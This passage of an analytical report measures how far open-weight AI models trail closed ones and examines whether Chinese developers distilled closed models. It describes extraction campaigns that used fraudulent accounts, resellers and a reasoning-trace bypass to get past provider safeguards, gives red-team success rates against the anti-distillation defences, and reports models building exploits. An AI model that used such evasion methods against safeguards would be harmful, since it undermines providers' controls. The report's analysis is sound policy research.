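The starting date also depends on what a user wants to do with the model. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted at the time that K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's paid service from 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1. Users who wanted to run or retrain it themselves had to wait until day 64, when Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that release.

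Raschka gives these lags for several major releases:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. That puts it about three months behind the best Chinese open-weight model.

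### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmarks, and counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as level with GPT-4 although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

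Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. For this estimate, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

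Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows the effect of the lenient rule. It came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. On the best estimates, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might be as good as some later closed models, and the lenient rule allows for that possibility.

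The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. The earlier figure averages over score levels and the later one over days, and four months is well within the earlier figure's interval.

The choice of tests matters as much as the rule. The GitHub user yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, pairs each leading open model with the earliest closed model that had the same Intelligence Index score. CAISI runs its own tests and fits its own ability scale. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while yaroslavvb put the same model 2.2 months behind. Other models show similar disagreements:

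| Open model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | No lag (Epoch AI) | 71 days (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (yaroslavvb) | About 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months, level with GPT-5.4 (yaroslavvb) | About 6 months, level with GPT-5.2 (CAISI) |

A claim that open models are "three months behind" means little unless it names the index. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag could also change on a different index. On the Intelligence Index, according to Willison, it scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Its lag on that index would be measured from the release of Opus 5.5, and would probably be shorter than 64 days.

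### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide AI's history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, choose benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months.

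It makes sense to choose tests that suit the period, since no benchmark from 2023 can distinguish between the models of 2026. But three eras are very few data points for a law of halving, and the result depends on which closed model is used to start each era and on the benchmarks. By Raschka's measure, the original R1 had already matched o1-preview after 130 days.

Other series differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In yaroslavvb's chart, the gap peaked near 10 months in December 2024 and then narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. Across a set of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and had grown by mid-2026. Raschka's lags vary too much to show a trend.

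Extending a trend line is even riskier. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on the Progress Index.

A chart can also show a shrinking gap when open models are catching up no faster than before. This can happen when the chart places each gap at the closed model's release date. If open models always take between two and eight months to match a closed one, a closed model from three months ago appears only if an open model has already matched it. The slower cases are missing, so the line slopes down towards the present. Dating each gap by the open model's release, as Raschka does, avoids this error.

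The evidence supports a lag of a few months on public tests throughout 2025 and 2026, but it isn't enough to say confidently that the lag is heading to zero or growing.

### What happens on tests that developers have not seen

All these indexes rely heavily on public benchmarks, which can overstate a model's ability in two ways. One is contamination, when the test's questions or answers end up in the training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. The other is tuning, when a developer trains a model on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, which teaches it a real skill but a narrower one than readers might infer from its score.

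Test contamination and benchmark tuning can raise the scores of both closed and open models, so they distort the measured lag only if open developers do more of them. Some evidence suggests they do. In mid-2026, across the same 17 benchmarks, open models were about four to six months behind closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag was the time between a closed model crossing a score threshold and an open model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart.

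The private figure for the gap may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host lowers the models' scores. Closed developers have also had some exposure to a few supposedly private tests. But a private test can still resemble the tasks that developers train on, so the gap in everyday work could be larger than either figure.

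Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed its ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it about two months behind the frontier. CAISI tested this claim for coding on SWE-bench Verified and on PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. Its score is the share of hidden tests the rewritten program passes.

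| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 89.6 | 80.1 |

Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 grows from 12 points on the public test to 19 on the private one. That looks like clear evidence of contamination or tuning, but the comparison is misleading. Near the top of a scale, each extra point is harder to gain. Item response theory deals with this by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These are the closed models' odds as multiples of GLM-5.2's:

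| Closed model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.8 | 5.6 |

By this measure, Opus 4.8's lead is the same on both tests. The stronger evidence comes from GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, whose leads are much larger on PortBench. (The odds are rough, because CAISI scores the share of tests passed and not whole tasks.)

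Even those two comparisons cannot show whether contamination or a difference in skill explains the results. Rewriting an entire program takes more sustained work than fixing one reported bug, and open models may be worse at it. GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench but trails it on SWE-bench Verified, so PortBench evidently measures something that varies a lot between closed models too.

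CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which undermines Z.ai's claim whatever the cause. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind on this kind of work, at least twice the lag that Z.ai's statement implies.

CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores in other subjects, so bad hosting does not explain the result. However, it gave every model the same token budget, which could lower the score of a model that reasons at length. It also switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards to reduce refusals, though this probably matters little for ordinary programming.

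Moonshot AI's own figures for K3.1 Pro need similar caution. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If accurate, these scores leave almost no gap on command-line coding. Moonshot made the model by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This could produce broad improvement, and Moonshot reports gains in every area, but reinforcement learning is also the stage at which a developer can most easily tune a model to tests.

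Later work by Epoch AI suggests a longer lag than its earlier four-month average. *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and by six to seven months in cyber ability.

### Closed models that the public cannot use yet

The lag is based only on public models, but a closed developer usually has a stronger model before outsiders can use it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a 114-day delay for Anthropic's Fable 5, assuming that training of the underlying Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026.

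On that assumption, Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 about 289 days after Anthropic finished training it, rather than 175. The longer figure slightly overstates Amazon's lag, because Amazon must also have finished Ergo before publishing it. It is the better measure of how far ahead Anthropic's researchers are, but the 175-day public lag is more useful for judging what an open release adds, since customers could already use Fable 5 in June.

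If closed developers delayed releasing their models for longer than before, open models would seem to catch up faster even if their progress had not changed. Cloutier and colleagues reject this explanation for the recent speed-up because the delay was longer for GPT-4 than for Fable 5. This comparison covers only two models, and one of the dates is a guess, but it shows no sign that the delay is growing.

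### From open weights to one graphics card

Few people can run the leading open models themselves. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives that model 2.8 trillion parameters. The top consumer graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, has 32GB of memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated what such a card can hold:

memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

A model with weights compressed to about four bits each needs around 0.54 bytes of memory per parameter. Epoch allowed 2GB for overhead and about 7GB for the cache, enough for 8,000 tokens in a typical design. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

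A 30-billion-parameter model therefore needs 16 + 7 + 2 = 25GB. It fits on the 32GB card but not quite on the older RTX 4090, which has 24GB. Solving the formula for the largest possible model gives about 40 billion parameters for the newer card and 27 billion for the older one. Much larger models are out of reach:

| Model size | Weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter | 32GB cards needed for the weights alone |
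|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 16GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 540GB | 17 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,512GB | 48 |

Like R1, Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, but even the 104 billion it does use would take 56GB. A user can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, or compress the weights further, with some loss of speed or quality.

Coding agents are harder to fit on ordinary hardware because their long contexts take up memory. Epoch estimated that the cache for 20,000 tokens needs about 16GB, which reduces the largest model that fits on a 32GB card from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. The SERA agents worked with 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. Designs with smaller caches ease this limit considerably, so Epoch's figures are rules of thumb.

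Ability reaches a single card mainly because developers keep making better small models. In its August 2025 study, Epoch compared the trend for models that fit on one card with the trend for the best models of any kind. The average lag was 6 to 12 months:

| Measure | Lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 |

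MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam. LM Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer, gave by far the longest lag. Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than the lag measured on exams. None of the four measures tests agents on real codebases.

That estimate is now more than a year old, but Epoch's May 2026 scores make it possible to follow one level of ability through both steps:

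| Date | Model | ECI | Days since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 (closed) | 147.3 | 0 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B (open, 235 billion parameters) | 145.8 | 100 |
| 25 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open, 35 billion parameters) | 144.9 | 315 |

Neither Qwen model reached o3's score, so each was behind the closed frontier by at least the time since o3's release. The first Qwen model, which has open weights, came out just over three months after o3, and the one that runs on a single card came out seven months later. The total of about ten months is within Epoch's older range.

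This is one example, and each score is uncertain by several points, so the true intervals could differ by months. Epoch also tested the small model as Alibaba hosts it, and a copy compressed to fit on a home computer may score slightly worse. By Epoch's formula, the 35-billion-parameter model needs about 28GB of memory, but Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that it runs on a 24GB card at 60 to 100 tokens per second. That is possible with a smaller cache or heavier compression than Epoch assumed.

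Published coding scores look even better but deserve less trust. DeepReinforce reported 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified for its 35-billion-parameter Ornith-1.0, slightly above the 75.3% CAISI reported for GLM-5.2. CAISI's settings tend to produce lower scores than other testers get, so the two results aren't comparable and don't show that a model for one card matched the leading open model in the month of its release. Nobody has reported a PortBench score for Ornith.

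Ahmad Osman's forecast allows much more time. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), he predicted that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal to GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025, so his forecast implies a total lag of about two years. At the ten-month pace of the Qwen example, such a model would have arrived in October 2026. Osman calls his estimate conservative, but he may be right to allow extra time, because long coding tasks need more skill and more memory for context than the exams behind the older estimates.

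### The price of the same ability

Smaller models can also benefit people who lack the hardware to run them, because paid services charge less for them. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the rate of decline varied widely by task.

Dubach more recently compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost $3.00 per million input tokens, with Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of the 35-billion-parameter model, which cost $0.10. That is a thirtyfold price difference between models released five months apart. Dubach calls their performance comparable, based on Alibaba's own tests. Epoch's index gives some independent support. Sonnet 4.5 scores 147.2 and the Qwen model scores 144.9, a difference well within the uncertainty.

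A lower token price does not lower the cost of a task by the same factor, because a weaker model may write more tokens, need more attempts or leave more for a person to correct. Artificial Analysis now tracks cost per task at fixed ability levels as well as price per token. Cost per task is a better guide for anyone paying for a coding agent.

The best open model has become more expensive to run, even though older abilities have become much cheaper. According to Willison, Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the leading open model. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. The output price is more than four times the $2.19 that DeepSeek charged for R1 at launch. Kimi K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as R1, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

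## How much of open models' ability was copied from closed ones?

Several Chinese developers have very probably trained open-weight models on the output of closed American ones, against the providers' terms of service. Nobody has measured how much of those models' ability comes from this unauthorised distillation. Rough estimates suggest it could shorten open models' lag behind closed ones by a few months, but they depend heavily on guesses about how much data the developers collected and what else they could have used.

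### What Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their models on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the three companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests covered |
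|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers |

DeepSeek is by far the best known of the three, but it accounts for under 1% of the exchanges.

Some of the details are hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

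Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic describes its logs but does not publish them. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Still, inventing such a specific claim would be a large risk, and other American companies describe similar activity.

### What OpenAI and the US agencies added

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. On 30 September, OpenAI reported another campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. This one began in early July and was an attempt to extract the models' reasoning traces, which customers normally see only as summaries.

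OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for this link. Over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI did not count how many of these attempts worked.

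In a joint advisory from September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the companies accused of distillation. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of the leading open models of 2026.

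A company can run a huge extraction operation and still get most of its models' ability from its own pre-training and reinforcement learning. The agencies are therefore wrong to infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of that ability.

The advisory also contains at least one clear mistake. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. Claude 3.7 appeared a month later, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant to include later updates to V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Oddly, their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI itself released under the Apache licence. These lists are not a reliable guide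 to which models were distilled from which, though the agencies may well have good intelligence that they cannot publish.

### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek says at least some of OpenAI's influence on its models may have been unintentional. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used in pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training. That denial rests on DeepSeek's word, conflicts with OpenAI's account, and does not cover fine-tuning.

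R1's training is better evidence. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and other groups have since improved Qwen2.5-32B in a similar way. DeepSeek may also have used OpenAI's reasoning traces, but it did not need them to produce a reasoning model.

Researchers have also looked for signs of another model's influence in the words a model overuses. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions one such analysis, in which DeepSeek seemed to switch from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of training text. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give it. A model could also pick up the same word choices from the public web, as DeepSeek's explanation implies.

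### Comparing the exchanges with known training sets

Anthropic counted exchanges, but training sets are usually measured in tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models at Ai2, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The same assumption gives these figures for each company:

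| Data | Tokens |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| DeepSeek's training set for the R1 students | 4.3 billion |
| Fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an Ai2 model | 20 billion |

On these figures, MiniMax collected at least 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its six students. Lambert thinks the combined MiniMax and Moonshot total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training (everything after pre-training), while DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next model.

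CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, makes the stronger claim that the extracted tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies. This is wrong for DeepSeek, whose exchanges probably held less text than that set. CNAS uses a figure of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's set, and even an equal three-way split would give each company only about 8 to 21 times that amount.

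The estimate depends heavily on how many tokens each exchange is assumed to contain. If an exchange means a single call by a coding agent, most of its tokens are repeated input. An average SERA trajectory had 35 calls, in which the teacher wrote 7,700 tokens, or about 220 per call. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain 2.9 billion tokens of new text, about a hundredth of the top estimate. They would make up roughly 370,000 trajectories, less than twice as many as the SERA team released publicly.

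A token count is also a poor measure of how useful the data was. A few hundred good examples greatly improved some of the students described earlier, but Lambert notes that output from a particular teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Some of the exchanges were requests for Claude to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but it can determine which of a student's attempts the training reinforces.

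No one outside the companies knows how much of the data ended up in a released model, or how much more the companies also collected unnoticed. CNAS points out that a customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. Anthropic may see little of that traffic. Google separately reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts, so Claude was not the only target.

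### How much longer would the lag be?

The obvious way to measure the effect of copying would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Nobody has done this because, as CNAS explains, analysts would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the copied data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, the result might not apply to later models.

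Epoch AI approaches the question through computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch asks whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and uses three pieces of evidence:

- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, they reached a given GPQA Diamond score with several times less pre-training compute. On MATH, a set of contest-style problems, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more.
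- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for a saving of at most sixfold.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but not tenfold. Epoch admits that the evidence is thin, and the three examples measure different things. The R1 example is slightly more relevant than Epoch realised. Epoch describes the R1 students as having access to the teacher's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek trained them on text alone, and a customer of a closed model can do much the same if the service returns the reasoning.

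Epoch doesn't convert its estimate into months. A rough conversion is possible if the frontier's effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, grows by a factor g each year. If distillation reduces the compute that a developer needs by a factor s, then

months saved = 12 × log(s) / log(g)

The growth rates here are assumptions for illustration:

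| Compute saved by distillation | Months saved if g = 10 | Months saved if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Threefold | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Fivefold | 8.4 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI put open models' average lag behind closed ones at four months in early 2026. If distillation gave a threefold saving, the lag without it would be about eight to ten months.

That is probably too high an estimate for unauthorised distillation, because a developer cut off from Claude could still distil from its own larger models, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, or from another company's open weights. In the SERA experiments, an open-weight teacher produced a better student than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The gain from unauthorised distillation depends on how much better the closed teacher is than the best permitted one, and the visible reasoning of open models reduces that advantage.

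CNAS reasonably replies that once one Chinese developer has copied a skill and published its model's weights, the others can learn that skill from the open model without using an American service. Some of the permitted teacher's ability may therefore come from earlier copying. Over several generations of models, the total effect could be larger than it appears from any one company's data.

CNAS also argues that competent companies in a fierce market would not put so much effort into the practice if it didn't help them. It cites remarks by two Chinese AI researchers about the industry's reliance on it, and also cites the scarcity of Chinese firms that sell expert training data. This is decent evidence that the companies expect a benefit, but we can't infer from it how large the benefit is. Buying a model's answers is fairly cheap compared with building a data centre, so even a modest gain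 could justify the expense.

Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect as a time gap. The best models now need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to generate its own attempts at tasks. Chinese developers' published research shows that they are good at reinforcement learning. A closed model can still help by writing the tasks or grading the attempts, so the shift to reinforcement learning only weakens the case that distillation is important.

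Amazon is not among the companies that the agencies accuse of copying, and its Ergo model was almost four months further behind at release than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That difference can't be used to estimate how much copying helps, because the two companies differ in far too many other ways.

An extra lag of zero to six months would fit this evidence. Zero to three months seems more likely for developers that can already run large-scale reinforcement learning and have strong open teacher models.

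### What the new defences can reveal

If closed developers stop most of the copying, and copying matters as much as the US agencies believe, open models should fall further behind. Anthropic and OpenAI announced stronger defences in the autumn of 2026. They restrict access to reasoning traces, use classifiers (models that screen requests and responses) to block attempts to copy their models, and ban groups of linked accounts.

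Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, not all the data they harvest. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

Even a 99% cut in the reasoning text distillers can collect might leave enough to be useful. If they had previously collected 400 billion tokens, 4 billion would remain, which is about the size of the set DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

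OpenAI tested its defences by having AI models play the attackers and adapt their approach to the target's responses. According to 日本時事新聞, these were the average success rates:

| Reasoning that the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| From the current question | 22.9 | 0.9 |

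The drops are large enough to be convincing, although the model and its defences changed at the same time. Human attackers with months to work may also find approaches that the simulated attackers missed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tested how much ability a student model loses when it is trained on summaries of the teacher's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports Anthropic's result, which used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. OpenAI used an Astra-class model as the teacher, gave the students some reinforcement learning afterwards, and measured them on two cybersecurity tests.

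| Test | Student trained on summaries (%) | Student trained on full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 71.8 | 80.4 |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro (OpenAI) | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Full reasoning clearly helped. However, the OpenAI scores come from runs in which the students could write about 520,000 tokens. At about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed, and students trained on summaries scored 18.0% while those trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%. Learning to reason at length probably helps a student only when it has enough tokens to do so.

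These gaps measure only the value of the hidden reasoning, because the students trained on summaries had also learned from a closed model. Protecting the reasoning therefore removes only part of what a distiller can gain. To remove the rest, a provider would have to identify distillers and stop selling them answers.

Anthropic is trying to do that too, at some cost. 许 reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. That token total is well above Lambert's estimate for the campaigns reported in February, though much of the traffic could again be repeated input. Anthropic puts wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%, but it charges for blocked requests, including those from legitimate customers.

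It is too early to see an effect on open models. Moonshot must have done most of the training for Kimi K3.1 Pro before Anthropic's announcement, because the model became available just eleven days later, on 23 October. The open models of 2027 will be a better test. If their lag grows to eight months or more, that would support the agencies' view, unless something else changed at the same time, such as access to chips. If the lag stays the same, distillation was probably less important than the agencies believed. But distillers might also have moved to less protected closed models, which is why Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar defences.

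### Is it wrong to distill a closed model?

All parties to this dispute accept distillation as a method. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and closed developers use it to make their own cheaper models. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged the Chinese companies' use a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. The fraudulent accounts and attempts to extract hidden reasoning are more serious than the training itself.

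Lambert makes this distinction in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He supports action against companies that break into protected reasoning or disguise who they are, but wants people to call this jailbreaking or abuse. He worries that the phrase "distillation attack" will give a bad name to a technique that most academic groups and small companies depend on. NVIDIA's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2 made Olmo with a mixture of open and closed teachers. Providers have rarely enforced their bans on using their models' outputs to build competing models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

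Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, "would do nothing" about distillation if he were in charge of policy, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). He says America could have its own distillation regime, and he wants smaller American developers to be free to train open-weight models on closed ones as ordinary paying customers, without stolen credentials. He argues that closed developers trained on other people's work without permission, so they should not dictate what customers do with the results. He also thinks the worst outcome would be a single company controlling the most powerful AI.

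The point about permission is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't settle what the rule should be. If anyone could legally copy a new model within weeks, its developer would find it harder to recover the training cost. Tan recognises this, and calls the balance "a tightrope" because he wants closed models to keep a price premium large enough to sustain their developers.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* proposes a compromise that would let developers pay to distill closed models that trail the frontier, while closed companies continue to block covert copying. The investment firm does not specify how old the models should be, what access should cost or which abilities should stay off limits. This would help American open-weight developers only if the models they could pay to distill were clearly better than the Chinese models they can already download for free. The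 best of those Chinese models were about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026, so a closed model much further behind would offer little except in areas where public benchmarks overstate what open models can do.

Lambert credits the investor Kevin Xu with the argument that cutting off Chinese companies could eventually backfire on the United States, because developers who rely on copying never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. The Chinese companies' skill at reinforcement learning makes this less convincing, since they are evidently learning at least some of those techniques already.

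## Does the spread of coding ability make cyberattacks easier?

Open-weight models have made some cyberattacks cheaper and less dependent on expert skill. In 2026 tests, one open-weight model took over a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, and another turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A few months earlier, only closed models could do this. There is much less evidence about how often criminals use open-weight models, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

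### Why coding skill carries over to attacks

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner doesn't want. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. For example, a function that returns the largest number in a list might crash if the list is empty. A programmer who notices this can add a check, but an attacker can use it to crash the program by sending an empty list. Real vulnerabilities are much harder to find and use, but the programmer and the attacker still both start by reading the code and working out where it goes wrong.

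Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Moonshot AI's model worked through simulated attacks much as a coding agent fixes a bug. The model built its own tools, diagnosed their failures and checked that each stage had worked before starting the next.

The overlap is only partial, though. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and several closed models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives each flaw together with its fix, and its score depends on how powerful an exploit it can build. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a collection of hacking puzzles. These are two closed models' odds of success as multiples of GLM-5.2's, calculated from CAISI's scores:

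| Closed model | SWE-bench Verified | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Compared with GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 is only slightly better at repairing software but far better at the hacking puzzles, while Opus 4.8 is far better at repair but only slightly better at the puzzles. A model's repair score is therefore at best a rough guide to its hacking ability.

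Developers can also train models for hacking directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Some of that increase probably came from the cyber training rather than from better coding ability.

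### The UK AI Security Institute's study

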